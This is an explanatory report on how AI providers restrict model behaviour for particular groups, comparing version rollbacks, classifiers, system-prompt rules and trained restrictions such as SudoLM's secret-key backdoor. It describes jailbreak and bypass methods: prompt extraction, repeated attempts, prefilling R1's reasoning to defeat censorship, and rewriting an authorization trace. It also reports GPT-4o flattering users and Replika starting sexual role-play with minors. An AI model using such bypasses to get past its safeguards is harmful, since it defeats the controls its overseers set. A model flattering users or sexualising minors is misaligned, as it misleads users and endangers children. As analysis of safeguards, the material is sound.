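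An account's opening date is an almost ideal scope signal because the company already has it, it is exact, and the user cannot change it. But it is a poor guide to who is at risk, because a cut-off date does not protect a child whose account was opened before it. Motherboard mentions earlier reviews by people who said they had told the app they were underage and that it had still tried to start sexual role-play with them.

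Few people seem to have used the option. The chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had gone back, according to *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023). She gave that figure the day after announcing the option, so the share may have risen later.

Reports differ on what the company had changed. Motherboard describes new filters, while Business Insider's *An AI company brought back a feature to restore their chatbot's 'personalities'* describes the remedy as a return to old conversation models. Users complained that their companion's whole personality had gone, which a filter that blocks only sexual messages shouldn't cause. Either the update changed more than the filter, or users felt that losing one part had spoiled the rest. The company gave them the old version back rather than trying to repair the new one.

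### Running a filter for some customers

A safety classifier can act on one kind of request and let the rest through. The serving layer first looks up which classifiers apply to the account and how strict they should be. If a classifier scores a request or answer above the threshold, the system refuses or sends the request to another model.

A provider can set different filters for different customers. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. The general public got Fable 5, which used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was notified.

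In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it would lift the cybersecurity filter for members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software. It also planned a programme for biology researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry filter but keep the cybersecurity one. A company with filters like these could switch one on for users in a single country in much the same way.

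Anthropic restricts everybody by default and exempts a short list of customers it knows. If it forgets someone, that customer stays restricted and will probably complain. A scoped rollback instead leaves the behaviour on by default, so anybody the provider fails to identify keeps it and has no reason to report the mistake.

Users also lose far less when only single requests go to another version than when all of them do. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions had a request handed to Opus 4.8. The company says Fable performed about as well as Mythos in the rest. If Anthropic had routed everyone to Opus 4.8, users would have had the weaker model even for ordinary tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets.

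In tests before launch, the filters kept Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, though the testers weren't trying to get past them. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt. The technique from Amazon's researchers that led to the export order was narrower than that.

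### The classifier added for Fable 5's return

Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with the government and training a new classifier against the technique in it. Anthropic says the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic's figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a method nobody had reported yet.

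The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. Without that number, outsiders can't judge whether the fix was worth the extra false alarms, because a filter that blocked every question about code would also stop the technique in 100% of cases.

Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. In Anthropic's own tests, it could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable and, like every other model tested, write the same demonstration. A user could therefore still get this output unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, because the handover removes only the capabilities that Fable has beyond those of Opus.

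Sending the covered group's requests to a weaker model makes sense if the provider is worried about an exceptional ability. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable passes to it. Switching models would not help when the output itself is unlawful, such as a picture that undresses a real person, because the weaker model may also be able to produce it. The system should refuse those requests outright.

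### How strict to make the filter

No classifier sorts requests perfectly, so the provider has to choose which mistakes it prefers. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits, ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities, and benign ones. It sets the threshold so that the classifier also blocks some requests that are probably benign. It calls these harmless but blocked requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

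The margin catches harmful requests that look fairly innocent, and it also limits the harm from small jailbreaks. If an attacker finds a wording that makes requests look a little safer than they are, the first to get through will be those just over the line for blocking, which were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported so far, including Amazon's, got only this far or slightly further. But Anthropic is judging its own lapse, and the US government had taken the matter seriously enough to restrict exports.

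To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a lenient setting, the classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, so it misses 100 harmful requests and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. At a strict setting, it catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5%, so it misses 10 harmful requests and blocks 49,950 harmless ones. The strict setting stops 90 more harmful requests but blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 444 for each additional harmful request stopped.

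Suppose the provider uses the strict setting only for a covered group that sends a tenth of the traffic, with the same mix of requests. The setting then blocks about 4,000 additional harmless requests instead of 40,000, and stops 9 additional harmful ones instead of 90. The ratio between the two is unchanged. People outside the group are unaffected, but those inside it have the same share of their harmless requests blocked as under a global restriction.

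Every patch of this kind also blocks some harmless requests, so a provider shouldn't patch every jailbreak with equal urgency. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability the user gains beyond existing tools, how many tasks the technique works for, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily other people could find the method. For the most severe class, it promises to start preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It drafted the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and the scheme was still a proposal in June.

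### Making a filter more precise

A provider can avoid part of this trade-off by building a better classifier. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday health questions. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in the company's tests.

The work took several weeks. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what it should block and allow, and described the harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on it. They then checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research, which could be used for either medicine or weapons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less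 capable model, which by August was Opus 5.

The 85% figure counts all handovers, whether or not the request was harmless. Anthropic doesn't report what share of harmful requests the old and new classifiers miss. Given how much the original filter blocked, most of the improvement probably comes from better separating harmless requests from harmful ones, but a small part could come from letting more harmful requests through.

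Anthropic says the cybersecurity filters in Fable 5.1, the September 2026 successor to Fable 5, produce 60% fewer false positives. This is partly because its policy now lets users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. In June, Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. A company can reduce false positives by permitting more, but it can't do this if a court or regulator has written the rule.

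These dates suggest that, in a scoped rollback, a provider that needs a result within a day can first block a whole subject for the covered group, then spend the following weeks training the classifier to let harmless requests through. In the meantime, the group loses many legitimate uses. For Fable's users, this stage lasted from 9 June to 7 August in biology.

Hiding a filter can also make it more precise. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes a post in which Anthropic said it had used safeguards that users couldn't see because it could aim them more narrowly, with very few false positives. When users can see a filter react, they can reword their requests until they get past it, so the company has to block a wider range of requests. Anthropic nevertheless called secrecy "the wrong tradeoff" and accepted more false positives on legitimate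 machine-learning work.

Telling users that a function is unavailable in their country also lets them infer that a VPN might bring it back. Hiding the restriction would still be worse for most people, because they would get poorer answers without knowing why and couldn't appeal against a mistake.

### Adding an instruction

The third method is to write the rule into the system prompt. The serving layer can add the rule, such as a ban on editing real people into revealing clothing, only to requests from the covered group. Or it can give everyone the same prompt with a condition ("if the user is in Italy, do not ...") and attach the user's country to each request.

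The unconditional sentence should be more reliable, because the model only has to follow it and people outside the group never have it in their prompts. With a condition, the model has to find the country label, decide whether the rule applies and then follow it. A user could also mislead the model by claiming to be somewhere else. The advantage of a single prompt is that engineers have only one text to maintain.

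In both cases the rule reaches the model as text, just like the user's message. OpenAI tries to give some text priority. It says its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has ranked instructions since September 2025 as root, system, developer, user and guideline, from highest to lowest. A ban that OpenAI places at the system level should therefore outrank anything an app builder or a user writes.

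However, the model has to learn this ranking in training, and no separate program enforces it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in its overview of safeguards that training can steer a model to prioritize system-level safety rules. It warns that people can get around such training by rewording a request, splitting it into steps or placing it in a different context.

The GPT-4o episode shows how quickly a prompt works and how reliable it is. OpenAI's first fix was a new system prompt on Sunday night, a day before it began to restore the old version of the model. According to Willison (2025), OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and that the company had found "an antidote". The old prompt had told the model to adapt to the user as the conversation went on.

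However, OpenAI later blamed mainly the model's training rather than the prompt, saying that new user ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Both may have contributed, and OpenAI published no rates that would separate their effects. The stronger evidence is that OpenAI went on to replace the model even though the new prompt had reduced much of the harm. It probably would not have done so if the new prompt had been enough.

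Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec already had an entire section against sycophancy. The Spec guides training and isn't a system prompt, so this is only indirect evidence about prompts, but it shows that a model can depart a long way from its developer's written rule.

Users may also find out what the prompt contains. Willison got the two versions of the GPT-4o prompt from a well-known hacker, Pliny the Liberator, who had tricked the model into revealing them. If a provider writes a precise regional ban into a prompt, somebody will probably extract it, and people can then look for wordings the ban doesn't cover. Bugs can also reveal instructions. In January 2026 OpenAI fixed one that had made ChatGPT's voice mode read users' own custom instructions back to them.

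Users can also get past an instruction by repeating a request. If the model obeys the ban in 98% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who sends the same request ten times has an 18% chance of getting the forbidden output at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰). After fifty attempts, the chance is 64%. Repetition helps less against a filter that checks only the request, because the same text normally gets the same score each time. This is a good reason to back up an instruction with a filter, or at least to limit the number of attempts.

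### Instructions for teenagers and other groups

The main advantage of an instruction is that it can tell the model what to do instead of refusing. OpenAI needs this for the principles for users aged 13 to 17 that it added to the Model Spec in December 2025. They require the model to refuse to take part in sexualised or violent role-play, or to help with dangerous activities or hiding harm from others. The model should also offer safer alternatives and, when there is a credible risk, encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult.

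A filter could handle the refusals but could not write a tactful reply to a frightened 14-year-old. A provider can count how often a flat ban on one kind of image fails, but rules like these call for judgement, so two careful readers might disagree about whether an answer complied. OpenAI did not give a figure for how often its models follow the principles when it announced them.

A few lines of prompt can also change much more than the provider intended, as the original GPT-4o prompt did. OpenAI sometimes makes such broad changes on purpose. In January 2026 it used a "Personality System Prompt Update", as its release notes call it, to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in chats on every subject. In May 2025 it edited GPT-4o's instructions so that the model would call the image tool when somebody asked for a picture. A provider could similarly tell the model not to call that tool for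 certain edits in one country, but it would need to check that the model doesn't become less likely to edit pictures in general.

OpenAI also lets users adjust the model's tone. Its first post about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, argued that a single default couldn't suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, and promised a choice of personalities. This works well for tone because the user wants the instruction to succeed. A ban on a harmful behaviour is harder to maintain, since the people it targets may try to get around it.

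### Choosing between the methods and combining them

The table compares the three methods for a provider that has already identified the group.

| | Another version | Stricter filter | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 24 hours for GPT-4o, with the old version ready | Quick if the filter exists; Anthropic needed about two weeks for Fable 5's new classifier | Within hours; OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt the same night |
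| Precision | Low: the group loses every improvement made since the old version | Medium: other subjects stay the same, but similar harmless requests get blocked | Potentially high, but the wording can alter tone and other behaviours |
| Reliability | Certain about which model answers; the old one may still have some of the behaviour | Over 99% against one known technique, by Anthropic's account; unknown against new ones | Probably the lowest, since the model may not obey and users can try again |
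| Ease of reversal | Easy while the provider still runs both versions | Easy to switch off, but slow to make more precise | Very easy: the provider deletes the text |

For most harmful behaviours, a filter should be the main control, because it affects only some requests and doesn't depend on the main model following instructions. Version routing is better when the fault affects everything the model writes, as GPT-4o's flattery did, because a filter would have to check almost every reply. An instruction is useful as an immediate first measure, and later for telling the model how to decline politely.

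Developers typically combine several safeguards instead of relying on one, according to the Frontier Model Forum. If an instruction stops 90% of forbidden outputs and a filter would catch 95% on its own, only 0.5% get through when the two fail independently. They often won't, because a request disguised well enough to get past the instruction may also get past the filter. The Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and together, since safeguards that work separately can still fail in combination.

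Every layer also adds settings that can go wrong. Three on/off filters, two system prompts and two model versions allow 32 combinations. A provider would use only a few of these, but it has to check each of those few after every update.

OpenAI had trouble with a much simpler set of options in January 2026. On the 10th, it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings, Standard and Light, but the update also unintentionally shortened it at a third, Extended. OpenAI restored Extended to its earlier level on 4 February.

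## Training a model to behave differently for different groups

A provider can also build the restriction into the model by training one set of weights on examples in which the right answer depends on a label for the user's group. OpenAI's training of Astra for users under 18 follows this principle. The serving layer still has to supply the label, so a wrong label does as much damage as it would with a filter.

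The model receives the label as text, much like an instruction in the system prompt. But training includes many examples of the behaviour this label should produce, so the behaviour depends less on the model's general tendency to follow instructions.

Researchers have tried this kind of training mostly on small open models, and mostly to protect information, such as medical records that only some staff may read. None of their experiments involved image editing, so the numbers are at best a rough guide to a case like Grok's.

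### A secret key in the system prompt

In *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to withhold part of their knowledge unless the system prompt contained a secret key. The key is ten random tokens (the word fragments a model processes), so ordinary users are very unlikely to type it by accident. Security researchers call such a trigger a backdoor. Attackers normally plant backdoors to make a model misbehave, but here the model's owner uses one to unlock answers.

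The main test restricted medical knowledge. The researchers took about 7,320 patient questions, with doctors' answers, from an online forum and set aside a fifth for testing. In the training data, they marked the detailed answer as preferred and a refusal as rejected when the key was present, and the reverse when it was absent. For questions on other subjects, they always marked the helpful answer as preferred.

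The training method is direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the weights to reduce this loss for each pair of responses:

loss = −log σ( β log [f(y₁ | λ, x) / f₀(y₁ | λ, x)] − β log [f(y₂ | λ, x) / f₀(y₂ | λ, x)] )

*x* is the question, *λ* the key, *y₁* the preferred response and *y₂* the rejected one. *f* is the model being trained, and *f₀* is a frozen copy made before training. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move away from the copy. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely to give the preferred response and less likely to give the rejected one. This changes which response the model favours, but nothing in the formula deletes medical knowledge.

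The three Llama models in the study made the right choice between answering and refusing in at least 99.7% of the medical test cases. They lost little general ability. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 65.2% to 63.9%. With the key, its medical answers were about as good as those of a model given ordinary training on the same data.

The second test used TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning, which means training a model to lose specific knowledge. TOFU contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. The researchers first taught the models all the profiles, then trained them to answer questions about a tenth of the authors only when given the key. Accuracy was 94.8% to 98.1%, but a model that ignored the key and answered everything would have scored 90.9%, because most of the questions were about unrestricted authors.

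The method in this test hid the restricted facts without removing them. With the key, Llama 3 reproduced them almost as well as before (0.976 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.983). Unlearning would have removed the facts for authorised users too, so a provider using it to restrict one group would have to keep a second version of the model for everyone else.

The researchers tested SudoLM with 30 wrong keys of three different lengths, and the models refused every time. But guessing the key is probably the least promising attack. Users have extracted system prompts before, including GPT-4o's, and anyone who finds the key can use it. The model learned the key during training, so the provider can't change it as easily as a password. Liu and colleagues list the fixed key and the restriction to two levels of access as limitations.

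In a scoped rollback, the serving layer would add the key to every request from outside the covered group. Anyone it could not identify as outside that group would stay restricted, as with Anthropic's exemptions for known customers.

### Making the model write out its decision

A provider may need to separate many groups and many kinds of content. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, trained models to check permissions in writing before they answer. The system prompt lists what the user may access, and any documents or tools carry their own labels. The model writes which permission the request needs, then which permissions the user has, and then whether they match. It then answers or refuses.

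The training data covers users with the right permission, users with permission for something else, and members of the public, who have none. In the second case, a user cleared for biology might ask about chemical weapons. This case is harder than the third because the model has to detect that a valid label doesn't cover the request.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using five datasets that cover knowledge in the weights, supplied documents and calls to phone functions. The models refused users without permission close to 100% of the time. On questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, accuracy for permitted users was at most about two percentage points lower than with ordinary training, and with Mistral it was slightly higher. On MMLU, it was between 3 and 10 points lower. MMLU had 57 permissions and the dangerous-knowledge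 test had only three, so finer distinctions may reduce accuracy more, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

The researchers then tried to bypass the models' refusals with hand-written jailbreaks, persuasive rewrites by GPT-4o, and PAIR, an automated attack that keeps revising its prompt. For users with the wrong permission, at most 0.3% of attempts succeeded on any of the three models. For members of the public, the two larger models did equally well, but the small Qwen model leaked in 6.5% of cases without any attack and in 9.1% under one of the jailbreaks.

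The failure of the PAIR attack against Chain-of-Authorization is weak evidence that the method is secure. When Li and colleagues ran the same attacks on their own reproduction of SudoLM, plain questions from users with the wrong permission succeeded between 79% and 100% of the time, while PAIR succeeded at most 13% of the time. PAIR probably did worse than plain questions because it distorted what was being asked.

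SudoLM's poor results in this retest call for similar caution. Its designers built it around one random key, but Li and colleagues tested it with a range of permission labels. On Llama, their version also answered only 24% of the dangerous-knowledge questions correctly for permitted users, compared with 68% after ordinary training, so something may have gone wrong in training it. Still, a 99% result in one laboratory may not hold after another team rebuilds the system for different groups.

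In a last experiment, Li and colleagues inserted a wrong judgement into the model's written check. Whichever stage they changed, the refusal rate for permitted users rose from 0% to 100%. The written decision therefore controls the answer. This is useful for auditing, but it also gives an attacker a target. Somebody who runs their own copy of the model could write "match" into the check and let the model continue from there.

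### Steering the calculation

Two other methods from 2026 leave the main weights alone and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Both rely on the observation that the activations shift in a consistent direction when the system prompt gives a different permission for the same question.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use this without any training. They run sample questions for each permission and average the activations in a few middle layers. This average is the permission's anchor. When a real request arrives, the system measures how far its activations are from the anchor for the user's permission. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the system moves them:

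new h = h + α(c − h) − β Σ(cⱼ − h)

Here *h* is the activation, *c* is the anchor for the user's own permission, and the *cⱼ* are the anchors for permissions the user lacks. The researchers chose α = 0.6 and β = 0.02, so the first term moves the activation 60% of the way towards the user's own anchor, and the second pushes it slightly away from the others.

The experiments used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 11,000 artificial questions about a company with five departments. The trained models had a violation score, which counts terms restricted to other departments, of 0.5% to 0.9%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the access rules were written into the system prompt. The advantage was larger when users pretended to have another role, which succeeded 8% to 10% of the time with the trained models and 28% to 31% with the written rules.

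Permitted users waited 10% to 25% longer for answers than with a plain prompt, and Gemma's answers met their requests 75% of the time, compared with 81% with written rules. The researchers tested only single questions, so a user might still collect restricted information piece by piece over a conversation.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by several of the same researchers, adds a small trained module for each permission. The researchers found that the shifts in activations involve few directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, where an activation consists of 3,584 numbers, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation between permissions.

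PERMIT therefore works only on a small set of directions. A matrix *R* reduces the activation *h* to a short list of numbers, *z* = *Rh*. In the better of two versions, the module for the user's permission turns this into *z′* = *Wz* + *b*, and the system adds the difference back:

new h = h + αRᵀ(z′ − z)

Training changes only *R*, *W* and *b*. In Llama 3.1 8B, these add roughly 145,000 parameters, or 0.0018% of the model. The serving layer can pick a module for each request, so one running model can serve several groups.

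The researchers used about 16,000 hospital documents for four roles, such as doctors and accountants, and gave each role four levels of access. In the table, leakage is the share of answers that revealed information above the user's access level. F1 measures how accurately and completely the answers gave the facts the user was allowed to have, where 1 is a perfect score.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: leakage | Llama 3.1 8B: F1 | Qwen2.5 7B: leakage | Qwen2.5 7B: F1 |
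|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rule | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rule in the system prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet, an earlier steering method | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |

The second row gives a measured leakage rate for a plain instruction. Small models like these probably follow instructions less reliably than the best commercial models, but a difference of 33 percentage points between two models of similar size is a good reason to test each model separately.

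On Llama, the researchers also added prompts that told the model to ignore its rules or pretend the user was an administrator. PERMIT's leakage rose to 1.0%, compared with 14.0% for the rule in the system prompt. Sun and colleagues don't claim PERMIT would withstand attackers who study the system and adapt. They recommend using it in addition to ordinary access control, which keeps forbidden documents away from the model.

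PERMIT has the best results of the four methods for a scoped rollback, but they come from one dataset and two models. A provider would also have to build new modules for each new model, partly because the useful layers differ. The anchor method works on layers 11 to 13 of Llama 3 8B and layers 19 to 21 of Qwen3 8B.

### Which inputs a change should affect

All of these methods need a definition of what should change. One comes from research on model editing, which corrects individual facts or opinions in a trained model. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. A good edit changes the model's answers to inputs within that scope and leaves its other answers unchanged.

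One example is an edit that makes a model name Boris Johnson as the British prime minister. The scope includes rewordings of the question, and also a true-or-false question about whether Theresa May is prime minister, even though that question doesn't mention Johnson. Cases just outside the scope are also difficult. If an edit changes the model's answer about the class of one ship, the USS Lawrence, a question about the class of the USS Sumner looks almost the same but should get the same answer as before the edit.

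Researchers test an edited model on two sets of questions. On questions inside the edit's scope, they count how often the model gives the new answer. On questions outside it, they compare the edited model with the original and count any difference as damage. For the second set, Mitchell and colleagues pick questions close in meaning to the edit, because almost any edit would look precise on random questions.

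Earlier editing methods adjusted the model's weights. Mitchell and colleagues found that models edited this way often gave wrong answers to questions loosely related to an edit, and that the methods could fail altogether after many edits. Their system, SERAC, stores edits in a memory separate from the model. A small classifier estimates the probability that a new question falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. An operator could withdraw an edit simply by deleting it from the memory.

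The scope of a scoped rollback depends on both the request and who is making it, whereas the scope of a model edit depends only on the request. If the provider bans undressing edits in Italy, the model's response should change only when a user in Italy asks for such an edit. It should stay the same when a user in Italy asks for a new background, and when a user in Brazil asks for either. A test that covers only users in Italy could miss most of the unintended changes.

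### How thirty examples spread

Training on even a few examples can change answers far outside the intended subject. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) measured this for political censorship in *R1dacted*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 reasoning examples, plus 0 to 30 in which the model evaded a question about Taiwan, then tested it on 200 new questions about Taiwan, 200 about ten other subjects sensitive in China, and a set of science questions.

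With 30 examples, about 3% of the training data, the model evaded 191 of the 200 Taiwan questions (95.5%). With ten examples, it evaded 82%, or 98.5% if every example used the same fixed refusal. This suggests that a provider could install a restriction with few training examples.

However, the model also began to evade more questions on the other sensitive subjects, which none of the added examples mentioned. It more often answered science questions without first writing out its reasoning. The evasive examples left out such reasoning, and the model seems to have copied this omission along with the evasion.

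Standard benchmarks showed little of this. The model scored 81.2% on one maths test, compared with 84.6% when trained on no evasive examples, and its scores on another maths test and a set of difficult science questions were slightly higher. A provider that checked only benchmark scores would have concluded that the restriction had stayed within its scope.

### DeepSeek R1's refusals

The experiment was part of a larger study of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Other chatbots had refused politically sensitive questions on their own websites, where a filter could be responsible. R1's restriction is in the weights DeepSeek released, so it still applies when somebody runs the model privately. Naseh and colleagues believe R1 was the first model with such a restriction in its released weights.

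The researchers collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. To separate political restrictions from ordinary safety refusals, they discarded any question that at least one of three other models treated as unsafe. From the rest, they kept the 10,030 English questions that R1 evaded. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in about 97% of these cases and refused outright in the others, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all the evasions.

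The researchers had selected the 10,030 questions because R1 evaded them. For a fairer measure, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 evaded every question on 66 of the subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86.

The restriction remained when the model was used in other places, but not every model derived from it inherited the restriction. DeepSeek had trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples drawn from R1, and these models evaded at most 0.3% of the 10,030 questions. Since a few examples were enough to pass on the Taiwan restriction, DeepSeek's training set probably contained hardly any evasive answers. A small number of examples that nobody deliberately included or excluded may therefore determine whether a derived model inherits a restriction.

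People who have the model's weights can also bypass the restriction. R1 skips its usual reasoning when it evades a question, so Naseh and colleagues began its reasoning for it with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary. This recovered full answers to 97.86% of the questions. The company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. The resulting model, R1-1776, evaded none of the 10,030 questions.

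Retraining may have made the answers less accurate. Naseh and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to compare R1-1776's answers with those R1 gave after the trick with the opening words. GPT-4.1 judged R1's answer more accurate in 58% of comparisons, and o3 in 62.5%. These judgements may be wrong, because both models also make mistakes about obscure facts.

### The same request about another country

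Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026; not the SudoLM team) tested how such political boundaries appear in current models. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing a guide to a new policy. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and invented towns, for a total of 216 prompts. The versions differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

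Ten models received the requests in English. They were four from China (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four from the US (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and two small models with downloadable weights, one from each country. The table gives the share of requests that each group refused.

| | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
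| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Small downloadable models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The gap of 62 percentage points for the Chinese models can't come from general caution, because the requests were otherwise identical. Kimi, for example, helped organise a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the researchers changed the city to a Chinese one. The American models also showed a gap. The study doesn't establish why, so Chinese regulation may not fully explain the larger gap.

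A simple comparison of Chinese and American models would have been much less convincing. The gap between the two countries' models was 18 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

The restrictions also went beyond what seems to be their main target. Research on Chinese censorship finds that it mainly targets collective action and leaves room for some criticism. The Chinese models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express a view (60% against 33%), even when the activity supported the government. But they also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anybody. Three of the four models could recognise the distinction, classifying such requests correctly 95% of the time when the researchers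 asked them only to classify. The fourth, Doubao, refused some of the classification tasks.

In Chinese, the models were more likely to deflect a request than to refuse it, and the gap in refusals between China and other countries was about 42 points smaller. In preliminary results from a separate test, an automated search for new wordings got past 74.5% of the Chinese models' initial refusals in English. The search could make up to 64 attempts per request, so the figure measures what a determined user might achieve.

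Liu and colleagues couldn't tell whether each refusal came from the weights or from software around the model. The small downloadable models also show a gap, and R1 proves that the weights alone can produce such a restriction, but a filter may cause some of the hosted services' refusals.

In either case, the restriction depends on the country the request is about, not on where the user is. A Canadian researcher who asks about a petition in Guangzhou may be refused, while someone in Guangzhou who asks about one in Toronto may get help. A provider that wants to follow one country's law can easily end up with this result if it trains the model to refuse certain topics, because the model has no information about the user's location unless the prompt includes it.

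### When training is worth it

The main argument for training is that the restriction stays in the model even when customers run it on their own servers, where the provider's filters and system prompt may be missing. Training can also teach the model the tact and judgement that rules for teenage users require.

Training is a poor way to switch off a behaviour at short notice. The provider has to collect examples, retrain the model and then check the rest of its behaviour, because training on thirty examples can change its answers to unrelated questions. It may have to repeat the work for the next version. If a court later lifts the ban, the provider can delete a filter the same day, but to remove a trained restriction it must retrain the model or go back to older weights and lose the improvements made since. It cannot remove the restriction from copies that other people have already downloaded.

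The activation methods avoid some of these problems. An operator can remove a PERMIT module to restore the original model immediately. But because the main weights never changed, a copy of them without the module has no restriction.

A restriction trained into a model remains in downloaded copies, which is also less useful when the restriction is meant for one region or group than when it is global. A downloaded model can't check who is using it. With Chain-of-Authorization, whoever runs the copy writes the system prompt and can give themselves the right permission. SudoLM requires a key, but one authorised user could publish it. If the provider instead trains the model to refuse regardless of the label, the restriction will apply in every country where somebody runs a copy, at least until somebody retrains it.

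## How language, wording and conversation history change the result

The behaviour can come back in some conversations even when the provider identifies the user correctly and applies the restriction to every request, because the model's answer depends on all the text it receives. This includes the language of the request, what users say about themselves, earlier messages, stored notes and any documents the model has looked up. The group label or added instruction is only a small part of that text. Filters that read the text have the same weakness.

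The leakage formula uses a single number, *r*, for how often the behaviour appears where the restriction applies. In practice *r* is an average over different kinds of conversation:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Each *w* is the share of the group's requests that belong to one kind of conversation, and the *r* beside it is the rate for that kind. The average can be low even if the restriction barely works in one kind of conversation.

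### The language of the request

In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot had a filter that blocked many questions about elections and showed a stock message instead of an answer. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) describe in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* how they audited the filter, initially for the research group AI Forensics. They wrote 100 questions that voters might ask, half about that year's European Parliament election and half about the US presidential election. They translated these into nine other languages and sent each version twice. They used a Dutch IP address wherever possible, which kept the apparent location the same while the language changed.

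Copilot blocked 93% of the questions about the European election in English and 23% in Greek. For the US election, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German. Dutch was among the least restricted languages, at 28%, even though the researchers were connecting from the Netherlands. A shortage of text in smaller languages can't fully explain this, since Copilot blocked fewer questions in German than in Polish. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was missing data, a technical oversight or a decision by Microsoft.

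An average can hide this difference between languages. If 80% of such questions in a country were in English and 20% in Greek, a provider that wanted to block them all would block 79% at Copilot's rates for the European election. Of the 21% that got through, almost three quarters would be in Greek.

Three months later, Stanusch and colleagues repeated 50 of the questions in four languages. The filter's blocking rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and was now roughly 30% in all four languages. The gap between languages had narrowed only because the filter had become much weaker in English. The researchers found the change by chance.

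Government bodies have tested more languages since then, though on other subjects. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by AI safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Human annotators judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

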